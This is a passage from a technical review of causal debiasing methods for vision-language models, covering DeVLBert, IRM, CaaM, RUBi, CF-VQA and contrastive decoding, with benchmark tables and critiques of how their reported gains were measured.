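The second assumption seems unnecessary for this step, because the average of a sum depends only on how often each object appears. But the derivation also assumes that the attention weights select exactly the true confounders and that the predictor is linear. In a further mismatch, DeVLBert leaves X out of the final prediction and predicts each item from a dictionary average selected by that item's own features. Cornille and colleagues therefore describe it as a search for causes of a single item rather than confounders of two.

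The original comparison was also uneven. ViLBERT trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and DeVLBert for 24, with more image regions masked in the second half. DeVLBert's scores came from its best checkpoint and ViLBERT's from its last. Cornille and colleagues retrained both models five times under the same conditions.

They also trained two variants, once each. The first leaves out the frequencies $P(z)$. The second replaces them with each object's frequency among examples that contain the item being predicted, which brings back the kind of conditional weighting that adjustment is meant to remove. The retrieval columns show how often the model ranked the right photograph first for a caption, with and without fine-tuning on that task.

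| Model | Retrieval, fine-tuned | Retrieval, not fine-tuned | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, originally reported | 58.20% | 31.90% | 70.90% |
| DeVLBert, originally reported | 61.60% | 36.00% | 71.50% |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.13% | 34.20% | 70.45% |
| DeVLBert, retrained | 61.06% | 35.19% | 71.05% |
| DeVLBert without frequencies | 61.12% | 34.08% | 70.76% |
| DeVLBert with conditional frequencies | 63.70% | 32.40% | 70.29% |

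DeVLBert's reported retrieval leads of 3.4 and 4.1 points became a deficit of 1.1 and a lead of 1.0, both about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the original retrieval advantage therefore probably came from the training schedule. Cornille and colleagues had slightly less data because some web images had disappeared, and they suspect that this lowered DeVLBert's scores.

They conclude that the method brings no noticeable improvement, which fits the retrieval results better than the VQA results. The VQA lead was 0.6 points, the same as originally reported, and chance may not explain it. The variants don't show whether deconfounding is responsible, because the one with conditional frequencies had the lowest VQA score in the table but the highest fine-tuned retrieval score.

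To check the confounders, Cornille and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,000 pairs of correlated objects. For each pair, five workers decided whether the presence of one object causes that of the other or something else causes both. For example, they judged that a shirt causes a sleeve, since removing the shirt would also remove the sleeve. At least four of the five workers agreed on 595 pairs. The researchers then measured how well DeVLBert's attention weights ranked causes above effects and mere correlates. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.70.

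The retrained models averaged 0.81, but Zhang and colleagues' released checkpoint scored only 0.68. For each of the ten most common objects, including "sky" and "woman", that checkpoint put over 90% of its attention on "butter knife". Yet it had the best score for retrieval without fine-tuning, 37.4%, so the models' good performance does not seem to come from identifying causes. Even the retrained model with the best ranking gave "key" and "brick" the most weight as causes of "man".

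### Why one dataset is not enough

The attention weights receive no training signal about causes, and observational data can supply only a limited one. Cornille and colleagues give an example in which street scenes contain rain clouds and umbrellas at these rates:

| | No rain cloud | Rain cloud |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 72% | 6% |
| Umbrella | 8% | 14% |

One explanation for the table is that rain causes umbrellas. It rains in 20% of the scenes, and umbrellas appear in 70% of the rainy scenes and 10% of the dry ones. But the same four percentages would result if umbrellas caused rain. Umbrellas would then appear in 22% of scenes and cause rain in 64% of those, and it would rain in about 8% of the rest. A hidden common cause could also produce the same table without either one causing the other.

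The two explanations differ only in what they predict about interventions. Putting an umbrella in every scene would leave rain in 20% of scenes if rain causes umbrellas, but raise it to 64% if umbrellas cause rain. More photographs of the same streets would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't help decide between the explanations. People prefer the first explanation because they know how weather works.

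The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues shows more generally that, for almost all causal models, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions. The data can still rule out some graphs when there are three or more variables. For example, if two independent variables become correlated once a third is held fixed, the third is probably a collider or an effect of one. The remaining graphs, which can't be distinguished using the data, form a *Markov equivalence class*. Cornille and colleagues suggest that the retrained models beat the random ranking by using such partial information.

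Data from a second source can help determine which way an arrow points. Suppose it rains in half of the scenes from another town. If rain causes umbrellas, they should still appear in 70% of rainy scenes, but the share of umbrella scenes with rain should rise from 64% to 88%. If the first rate stayed the same and the second changed, that would be evidence for the arrow from rain to umbrellas, provided that the towns differ only in how often it rains.

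### Training with known groups or environments

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) applies this idea to prediction. It needs training data from several *environments*, which are sources in which the spurious correlation differs in strength. It then searches for features that predict the label in the same way in all of them.

Suppose photographs of birds come in equal numbers from two websites. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the photographs on one site and 80% on the other, while the bird's shape indicates the type correctly in 90% on both. For a classifier that uses only the background, the best single confidence is 87.5%, which is too low for the first site and too high for the second. A classifier that uses only the shape can be 90% confident, which is correct for both sites.

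IRM penalizes the mismatch. In the form that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, use, the loss for a classifier $f$ is

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w \cdot f)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $L_e$ is the ordinary loss in environment $e$ and $w$ is a dummy factor that scales the classifier's scores. The derivative is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not improve its fit in that environment. In the example, it is about −0.15 and +0.15 for the background classifier, and zero on both sites for the shape classifier. The two values for the background cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training has no reason to correct them.

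*Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimization, needs a group label for every training image, such as "waterbird on land". Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f)$$

A large network can reduce even this loss to zero by memorizing the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks, therefore emphasize regularization, which limits how closely the network fits the training data.

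*Last-layer retraining* needs only a smaller balanced dataset. After ordinary training, one freezes the network and retrains its final layer on data without the spurious correlation. The method builds on Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's finding that networks trained on biased data often learn the intended features but rely too much on the spurious ones (summarized in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, Patil, Maharana and Bansal, 2023). It can't help if the network never learned the intended feature, as in the artificial data of Shah and colleagues. Patil and colleagues also note that balanced data are hard to create for VQA.

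Ordinary training can match some of these methods. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of adapting a CLIP model to Waterbirds:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 77.1% |
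| PURGE, the paper's own method | 90.9% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned model, which used no special loss for robustness, did better on the worst group than group DRO. It was trained on the paper's own data derived from Waterbirds, so the choice of data may explain much of its lead over ordinary training. Either way, comparing a special method with a single ordinary baseline can make the method look better than it is.

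IRM has a mixed record. Patil and colleagues report that LXMERT scored 41.2% on VQA-CP without IRM and 42.7% with it. They trained these models from scratch because LXMERT's usual pretraining includes VQA v2, which would leak test questions. Their own back-door method, ATE-D, reached 42.2%. It compresses a trained model's features with a small autoencoder, which is meant to keep only the simplest and most common patterns. It then clusters the compressed features into a dictionary of confounders and gives less weight to features that resemble the entries.

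A related method, TE-D, learns a compressed "confounder" vector and subtracts it from the model's features. It reached 43.4%. A classifier that used only this vector answered 28% of the test questions correctly, and its most frequent answers matched those in the training data. This is direct evidence that the vector contains dataset bias. DeVLBert's attention weights don't provide such direct evidence. But the gains of 1.0 and 2.2 points are small, and two other methods in the same comparison, GenB and D-VQA, exceeded 52%.

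### CaaM: learning the groups

CaaM, the causal attention module of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, is designed for image classification without environment labels. It uses back-door adjustment and has little in common with CATT, despite the similar name. It divides the images into groups, each of which represents one value of the confounder.

Grouping images by background label leaves some combinations of background and object without examples. There are hardly any photographs of fish in the sky, for example, so a "sky" group would contain no fish and the back-door formula would lack a rate for them. Merging backgrounds into larger groups solves this but creates another problem.

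In the paper's example, one merged group contains birds against sky or grass. The birds in the sky have spread wings, while birds in the other groups mostly have folded ones, so a spread wing predicts "bird" better in this group than in the others. A method that keeps only features that are equally predictive in every group discards the wing along with the sky, even though a wing is a good reason to call something a bird. Wang and colleagues call this *over-adjustment*. The wing is a mediator between the image and its label, so discarding it is the same error as adjusting for blood pressure in the drug example.

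CaaM tries to find better groups by alternating between two tasks:

1. Two attention maps divide the image features between them. Whatever one emphasizes, the other suppresses. The network learns to classify images from both together, while an IRM penalty pushes the first map toward features that predict equally well in every group.
2. With the network fixed, the program regroups the training images so that predictions from the second map become as unstable across groups as possible.

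After several rounds, the classifier uses only the first map. If each new group contains some birds with spread wings, the wing is no longer correlated with the sky, and the first map can keep the wing.

The table shows results for ResNet18, a small image network. NICO tests it on animals in unfamiliar settings, and three of the ten settings for each animal never occur in training. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, and its score here is an average over groups of images with similar textures. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that standard classifiers misclassify. The "given groups" are based on human labels for NICO and automatic clustering for the ImageNet tests.

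| Method | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42.61% | 94.40% | 33.67% |
| With ordinary attention | 42.46% | 94.09% | 34.31% |
| Mixup | 41.46% | 94.79% | 37.71% |
| IRM, given groups | 41.46% | 94.41% | 33.52% |
| CaaM, given groups | 45.77% | 94.96% | 35.60% |
| CaaM, learned groups | 46.62% | 95.83% | 38.55% |

IRM did no better than ordinary training, even with human labels. CaaM gained 4.0 points on NICO and 4.9 on ImageNet-A. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and has no causal component, achieved most of that gain on ImageNet-A but none on NICO. With a small vision transformer, CaaM gained only 2.0 points on NICO and 1.1 on ImageNet-A.

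In an ablation of the regrouping step that used random groups in every round, accuracy on NICO was 43.38%, so most of the gain depended on learning the groups. CaaM also placed 78% of its attention inside the rectangles that mark the objects in ImageNet-9, compared with 70% for ordinary attention.

Learned groups are still limited by coming from a single dataset. Any imperfect feature, whether a bird's shape or its background, will look unstable if the images where it works are put in one group and those where it fails in another. Which feature CaaM rejects therefore depends on the network's design and on what the network happens to learn first. The results suggest that these influences helped on the three test sets, but the back-door formula doesn't guarantee that they will help elsewhere.

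### Medical VQA and multimodal language models in 2026

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a confounder dictionary with an *instrumental variable*, a variable that affects X, has no connection with the hidden confounders, and affects Y only through X. For example, when a lottery decides which patients receive a drug, researchers can use the lottery as an instrumental variable to estimate the drug's effect, even if nobody has recorded the patients' general health.

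Xu and colleagues' dictionary contains 64 clusters of image regions and a list of frequent medical terms. Their derivation relies on visual and textual confounders being independent, although they motivate the method by arguing that the two are often entangled. The method uses attention weights instead of the frequencies $P(c)$, so it departs from the formula in the same way as CATT.

The network computes both the instrument $I$ and a supposed hidden confounder $C$ from the same image and question, and training minimizes the information they share. More seriously, independence from this learned $C$ doesn't imply independence from the real confounders, such as unrecorded traits of the patients. Another loss term reduces the information that $I$ carries about the answer, but the model predicts the answer from $I$ alone, so removing all of that information would make the instrument useless.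 In practice, the result is a compromise between removing the information and predicting the answer, and it may work mainly as regularization.

| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 78.3% | 83.0% | 59.9% |
| Dictionary only | 80.9% | 85.8% | 63.9% |
| Instrument only | 81.4% | 85.2% | 61.1% |
| Both | 82.5% | 88.6% | 66.4% |

Replacing the complete model's dictionary with random vectors lowered the scores to 76.5%, 83.6% and 59.4%, so the dictionary's content matters. But these tests are in-distribution, and useful medical features could raise the scores without removing any confounding.

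Xu and colleagues also tested the model on SLAKE-CP, which, like VQA-CP, changes the answer distribution between training and test. The model scored 52.9%, compared with 49.2% for the best earlier method. The comparison doesn't include the same model without its causal components, so it doesn't measure how much of the 3.7-point gain comes from them.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* takes a more direct approach, which it calls PURGE. It works on existing multimodal models, without estimating an adjusted probability. In its most successful version, a language model proposes cues that often accompany an object, and a detector finds them in COCO photographs. Two sets of examples then serve for fine-tuning:

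- Photographs with the object but without the cue, where the model should keep answering "yes" when asked whether the object is there.
- Photographs with the cue but without the object, where training lowers the probability of "yes".

The table shows accuracy on held-out photographs with every combination of object and cue.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
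|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

In the fine-tuning data, the object is always absent when the cue is present, so a model could learn the opposite shortcut and answer "no" whenever it detects the cue. Such a model would fail on the test photographs that contain both the object and the cue. Since worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 28 points, the models can't simply have replaced one shortcut with its opposite. But worst-group accuracy is still only about 60%, which is not far above guessing for a yes-or-no question.

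On MM-SpuBench, LLaVA improved from 59.7% to 71.9% or 78.3% (the paper gives both figures). In the analysis with the higher figure, 464 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The comparisons for these multimodal models don't include a version fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary yes-or-no questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. On Waterbirds, where the paper does include a fine-tuned CLIP model, PURGE led by 2.5 points on the worst group.

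## Subtracting what the question alone predicts

The methods in the last section have to estimate a confounder that nobody recorded. The language prior is easier to capture, because a network that receives only the question will learn it from the training answers. Several methods therefore train such a network, called a *question-only branch*, alongside the main model. RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard the branch after training, while CF-VQA keeps it and subtracts its contribution from the final scores. Some decoding methods for multimodal language models perform a similar subtraction.

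### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, use the branch to change how much each training example counts:

1. The main network computes a score for each candidate answer from the image and the question.
2. The branch computes a mask from the question alone, with a value between 0 and 1 for each answer.
3. Training multiplies each score by its mask value and applies the usual loss to the results. A separate loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself.
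4. After training, the branch is removed and the main network answers with its own unmasked scores.

In the paper's example, the question asks for the color of a banana, and the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for other colors. The mask reduces the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 for a photograph of a yellow banana and increases it from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The green banana's loss goes from about three times the yellow one's to 20 times, so the exceptions have much more influence on training.

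The main tests used S-MRL, a fairly simple VQA network. RUBi raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 47.1% on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it from 63.1% to 61.2% on VQA v2. A much simpler method, sampling the training questions so that all answers to a given question type were equally common, reached 42.1% on VQA-CP v2. On UpDn, RUBi's overall gain was smaller (39.7% to 44.2%), and accuracy on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers fell from 46.1% to 39.6%.

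RUBi probably does not make networks attend to the right part of the image more often. Cadene and colleagues compared attention maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. With RUBi, the correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for S-MRL and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn, while the correlation between people was 0.623.

### Learned-Mixin

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the biased model first. For VQA-CP, it receives only the question's type (its prefix). They then train the main model as part of an ensemble with the biased one. If $b$ is the biased model's probability for each answer and $p$ the main model's, the ensemble predicts

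$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is a weight that the network learns to set for each example $x$. The loss applies to $\hat{p}$, but only the main model answers test questions.

With $g = 1$, the ensemble multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and $b$ is 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "green". If the main model gives each answer 50%, the ensemble gives "yellow" 80%, so the main model learns little from photographs of yellow bananas. For a green banana, the main model has to give "green" 80% before the ensemble gives it 50%.

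This fixed product is justified if the biased features and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't, using a three-class task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They added a marker that usually indicated the correct class, and a second marker that showed when the first one was random. When the first marker was random, an unbiased model would have assigned a probability of 33% to the class it indicated. The fixed product assigned only 22.5%, because the main model had learned to cancel the biased model's prediction in advance. With the learned weight, the figure was 34.5%.

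The main model can learn the bias itself and set the learned weight $g$ to zero, which switches off the biased model. Clark and colleagues therefore tried adding a penalty that keeps the biased model's contribution far from uniform. The table shows results for UpDn, with the VQA v2 figures from Niu and colleagues.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 63.5% |
| Fixed product | 39.9% | not reported |
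| Learned weight | 48.7% | 63.3% |
| Learned weight and penalty | 52.1% | 56.4% |

The version without the penalty has the better balance, gaining over 9 points on VQA-CP with almost no loss on VQA v2. Clark and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so 52.1% is optimistic. They point out that in such ensembles in general, the main model has little to learn from examples the biased model already answers correctly, which effectively shrinks the training set.

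### CF-VQA: total, direct and indirect effects

Niu and colleagues object that discarding the branch also discards the useful language context it has learned. Their method, CF-VQA, has three branches, each of which gives every candidate answer a score:

- $z_q$ comes from the question alone.
- $z_v$ comes from the image alone.
- $z_k$ comes from an ordinary VQA network that receives both.

The most successful way of combining them, called SUM, is

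$$h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Training applies the usual loss to this fused score, and also to $z_q$ and $z_v$ separately.

The method then compares the fused score with what it would have been if some of the branches had received no input. A network can't process a missing image or question, so a constant $c$ replaces the score of any blocked branch. It is the same for every answer, which amounts to assuming that a branch without input guesses blindly. Three effects follow:

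$$\text{total effect} = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(c, c, c)$$

$$\text{direct effect of the question} = h(z_q, c, c) - h(c, c, c)$$

$$\text{total indirect effect} = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c)$$

The *total effect* is the change in an answer's score when the network receives the question and image instead of neither. The *direct effect* is the change when only the question branch receives its input, and Niu and colleagues identify it with language bias. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the *total indirect effect*, and CF-VQA chooses the answer for which this is highest. (The name is slightly loose, because the result also includes the image's own direct route to the answer.)

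In the same terms, RUBi and Learned-Mixin use the *natural indirect effect*, which measures what the joint branch adds while the question branch is blocked. Ranking the answers by this effect gives the same order as ranking them by $z_k$ alone.

These effects are all on the network's own score, so there is no hidden confounder to adjust for. But the result depends on $c$, which stands for something the network never computes.

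### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the two possible answers are "yellow" and "green", with $c = 0$ and an image-only score of 0 for both. The question branch gives "yellow" 3 and "green" 0. One photograph shows green bananas. The other shows yellow bananas, but noise makes the joint branch also give "green" a score of 0.2.

| Photograph | Answer | Joint score | Fused score | Subtracted term | Difference |
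|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green bananas | yellow | 0 | −0.049 | −0.049 | 0 |
| Green bananas | green | 2 | −0.127 | −0.693 | 0.566 |
| Yellow bananas | yellow | 2 | −0.007 | −0.049 | 0.042 |
| Yellow bananas | green | 0.2 | −0.598 | −0.693 | 0.095 |

For the green bananas, the fused score is higher for "yellow" (−0.049) than for "green" (−0.127), which gives the wrong answer. After the subtraction, "green" correctly scores higher, at 0.57 to 0. For the yellow bananas, the fused score gives the right answer, but after the subtraction "green" scores higher, at 0.10 to 0.04. This is *over-correction*, because the joint branch strongly favored "yellow" but the subtraction lowered its score too much, as the question had already made it likely.

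The logarithm causes the problem because it keeps the fused score from rising above 0. "Yellow" starts at −0.049 from the question alone, so no photograph can add more than 0.049. "Green" starts at −0.693 and can gain up to 0.693, so it wins whenever its joint score exceeds about 0.1, however clearly the bananas are yellow. The joint scores alone would have given the right answer for both photographs.

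The formula also preserves less of the useful context than one might expect. Suppose the question branch gives the answer "two" a score of −5, because the question asks for a color, and the joint branch gives it 1 by mistake. The difference is then 0.99, which is higher than the result for the correct answer, "green", for the first photograph. When two answers have equal support from the joint branch, the subtraction favors the one that the question makes *less* likely. Training could prevent this by making the joint scores of such answers strongly negative, but their fused scores are already low, so the loss does little to push the joint scores down. This may explain why CF-VQA sometimes names a prominent object when the question calls for a number or a yes or no, a behavior reported in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023).

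The value of $c$ controls how strong the correction is. If $c$ is very high, the subtracted term is close to 0 for every answer, and the fused score alone determines the answer. If $c$ is very low, the subtracted term approaches $z_q + 2c$, so the method subtracts the whole question score. Niu and colleagues state that the bias remains in both cases, but for very low $c$ this overlooks that $z_q$ differs between answers. Training sets $c$ so that the question-only distribution is about as sharply peaked as the full one.

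### Results and their dependence on the constant

The table shows results for S-MRL. The model in the third row is trained with CF-VQA's method but answers with the joint branch alone, so comparing it with the last row isolates the effect of the subtraction.

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes or no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% | 63.10% |
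| RUBi | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | 61.16% |
| CF-VQA training, no subtraction | 48.27% | 74.60% | 20.96% | 41.96% | not reported |
| CF-VQA | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% | 60.94% |

Most of CF-VQA's gain comes from yes-or-no questions. That part of the gain is suspect because a model can score higher on VQA-CP by preferring whichever answer was rarer in training. The extra branches account for more than half of the total gain before any subtraction. The subtraction adds 6.8 points overall, with gains of 16 points on yes-or-no questions and 3.7 on "other" questions, but only half a point on number questions.

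The gain also depends on assuming that a blocked branch guesses uniformly. When Niu and colleagues made the constant follow the training set's answer distribution, CF-VQA scored 38.06%, slightly less than ordinary training. When they let the network learn a separate constant for each answer, it scored 27.52%. They defend the uniform assumption by arguing that people without any information would guess wildly, and that this assumption gives a safe estimate of the language effect. But someone who knew the dataset could sensibly guess its most common answers without seeing the question. The causal argument doesn't determine which distribution is right, and the strongest evidence for the uniform one is its score on the VQA-CP test set.

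On VQA v2, where the language prior still helps, CF-VQA lowers S-MRL's accuracy by 2.2 points. Niu and colleagues also held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without a change in the answer distribution. The comparison includes both SUM and harmonic fusion, a gentler way of combining the branches that passes each branch's score through $\sigma$ and multiplies the results. The paper's supplement mislabels two of the four results, but they can be identified from their test scores.

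| Base model and fusion | Same distribution as training | Changed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, harmonic | 65.47% | 49.74% |
| UpDn, SUM | 63.08% | 53.55% |
| S-MRL, harmonic | 60.29% | 51.27% |
| S-MRL, SUM | 57.86% | 55.05% |

With both base models, switching from harmonic fusion to SUM gains 3.8 points on the changed distribution and loses 2.4 on the original one. The held-out results don't include ordinary training, so they show the trade-off between the two fusions but not how much the method loses relative to ordinary training.

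Some of the problems in the worked example are specific to SUM. Niu and colleagues also applied their subtraction to RUBi, where it gives $(z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q)$. With $c = 0$ and the scores from the example, this formula picks the right color for both photographs, because the question score multiplies the joint score. This version reached 54.69% on VQA-CP v2 and 60.53% on VQA v2, close to CF-VQA on both.

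### Later variants

PW-VQA, a method by Vosoughi and colleagues, subtracts the image's direct effect as well as the question's, and combines the branches with a different formula. It raised S-MRL's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 60.26%. On number questions it scored 59.1%, compared with 21.5% for CF-VQA. It did about as well as CF-VQA on "other" questions and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions.

Better counting probably doesn't explain this, because on VQA v2 PW-VQA answered 43.2% of number questions correctly and CF-VQA answered 43.9%. Number scores on VQA-CP can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to counting. When Niu and colleagues let the network learn a separate constant for each answer, accuracy on number questions rose to 37.9% while overall accuracy fell by half. Vosoughi and colleagues also chose their settings by hand and validated on the test split.

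*A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two language branches. One receives the whole question and is meant to capture links between particular words and answers, such as answering "right" whenever a question contains "hand" and "holding". The other receives only the question type and captures how common each answer is for that type. The method subtracts both effects, using the same fusion and the same kind of learned constant as CF-VQA.

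*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) adapts the idea to questions about text that require combining facts from several paragraphs. If only one paragraph contains a range of dates, a model can answer a question that begins "Until when" without following the chain of facts. To estimate such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues run the model with one paragraph intact and the others replaced by random ones, and again with that paragraph corrupted. During training, they attribute part of the prediction to these two runs and the rest to genuine reasoning.

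They measured shortcuts with a modified test set, where a high score means a model can succeed without connecting the facts. With BERT as the base model, this score fell from 64.1 to 54.6 for identifying the supporting sentences, but only from 47.5 to 45.5 for the answers. Accuracy on the original test hardly changed. With another base model, DFGN, the shortcut score for answers rose from 44.5 to 48.3.

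### Contrastive decoding in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models produce a score for each possible next word, or part of a word, so a similar subtraction is possible without any training. *Visual contrastive decoding* (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced, runs the model on the image $v$ and on a copy $v'$ blurred by random noise. With $\ell$ for the scores, it chooses the next word from

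$$\text{softmax}\big[(1 + \alpha)\, \ell(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\, \ell(y \mid v', x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The noisy image plays the part of the blocked input in CF-VQA. Leng and colleagues show that as they add noise to a picture of a black banana, the model increasingly prefers "yellow" and "green" to "black".

Suppose the model scores "yellow" at 2 and "black" at 1.8 with the clear image, and "yellow" at 2.5 and "black" at 0 with the noisy one. The formula gives "yellow" 2 × 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 and "black" 2 × 1.8 − 0 = 3.6, so the model now answers "black".

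Without a safeguard, the subtraction could also promote absurd words just because they score even lower with the noisy image. VCD therefore keeps only words whose original probability is at least a fraction $\beta$, usually 0.1, of the most likely word's. This *plausibility constraint* doesn't prevent every over-correction. If the image shows a yellow banana and "yellow" scores 3 and "green" 1 with the original image, but 2.9 and −2 with the noisy one, "green" passes the constraint and gets the higher final score, 4 against 3.1.

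The main test is POPE, a set of questions that ask whether an object is in the image, with "yes" correct for half of them. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the dataset ("popular"), or because they often appear with objects that are in the image ("adversarial"). On COCO photographs, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3% to 87.7% with random objects and from 79.0% to 80.9% with adversarial ones. LLaVA-1.5 therefore gained less in the adversarial setting, where misleading co-occurrence matters most, but InstructBLIP gained about the same in both settings.

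CausalMM, by Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, alters the attention instead of the image. It replaces the attention weights in the vision encoder, the language model or both with random, uniform, reversed or shuffled ones, and runs the model again. It then adds the difference between the original scores $\ell$ and the altered ones to the original:

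$$\ell + \gamma\big[(\ell - \ell_{\text{vision altered}}) + (\ell - \ell_{\text{language altered}})\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues describe this as back-door adjustment, with the model's visual and language priors as confounders. But these priors are part of the model's fixed parameters and don't vary from one question to the next. There is therefore no distribution of confounder values to average over, and the method doesn't compute such an average. Replacing the attention weights does intervene on the network, which makes the calculation closer to CF-VQA than to the methods of the last section.

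With LLaVA-1.5, CausalMM raised POPE accuracy on COCO from 83.5% to 88.9% for random objects and from 78.6% to 83.7% for adversarial ones, better than VCD in the same tests. Zhou and colleagues also report large gains on VLind-Bench, which is designed to measure language priors. On open-ended questions, however, GPT-4o's overall rating rose only from 84.7 to 85.0.

### What the gains from contrastive decoding consist of

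The baseline for both VCD and CausalMM is *sampling*, which picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely word and suits yes-or-no questions better. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that much of the reported improvement comes from this difference. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 assigns a probability of 91.2% to the correct answer "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling answers wrongly 8.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the plausibility constraint removes every word with a probability below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model always answers correctly, even without the subtraction.

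Yin and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 using greedy decoding, with and without VCD, to separate the two influences. The second set of photographs came from GQA.

| Input or method | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, "yes" answers | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image only | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
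| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD's advantage shrinks to 1.5 points on COCO, and on GQA it makes results worse. The noisy image mostly makes the model answer "no", whereas VCD assumes it makes the model imagine objects. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore pushes the model toward "yes", which helps when the model says "yes" too rarely and hurts when it says "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains on POPE by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and by changing close decisions to "yes".

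Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined whether the correction depends on the model being wrong. For questions that a model answered "yes", they measured how strongly each method pushed the answer toward "no". A useful correction should push harder when the object is absent. In random pairs of one wrong and one correct "yes", VCD pushed the wrong one harder 52.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 63.9% for a related method, instruction contrastive decoding, which adds a misleading instruction to the prompt instead of noise to the image. It was 69.1% for another, self-introspective decoding, which keeps only the least important parts of the image.

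Bendre and colleagues consider even these results too weak to be useful, because the object's presence explained less than 3% of the variation in the correction. That figure may be low partly because few "yes" answers are wrong, and 69.1% is clearly above chance. Their stronger evidence against self-introspective decoding is that, on average, it pushed both wrong and correct answers toward "yes". It favored the correct answers more, but still made the errors more likely.

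The same study found that greedy decoding accounts for most of the reported improvement in captions. Replacing the correction with random numbers of similar size worked at least as well. Neither group of critics tested CausalMM, but its POPE results use the same sampling baseline, so they probably overstate its benefit too. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO with random objects, CausalMM scores 88.9%, which is 5.4 points above sampling but less than 2 points above the greedy result that Yin and colleagues report.

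## Training on counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an item with one relevant change, after which the correct answer changes or should stay the same. CF-VQA compares counterfactual scores inside a network without any new data. Counterfactual training instead adds the changed items to the training set, in four steps:

1. Choose what to change, such as an object in the image or a word in the question.
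2. Make the change, for example by masking the object or replacing the word.
3. Assign the correct answer to the new item.
4. Train on both versions.

If a program recolors a yellow banana green, a network that answers from the question alone will be wrong on at least one of the two pictures, so training rewards it for using the image. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2020) shows why step 4 needs both versions. On two text tasks, classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and those trained on the revised texts failed on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each kind as classifiers trained only on that kind.

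### CSS: masking objects and words

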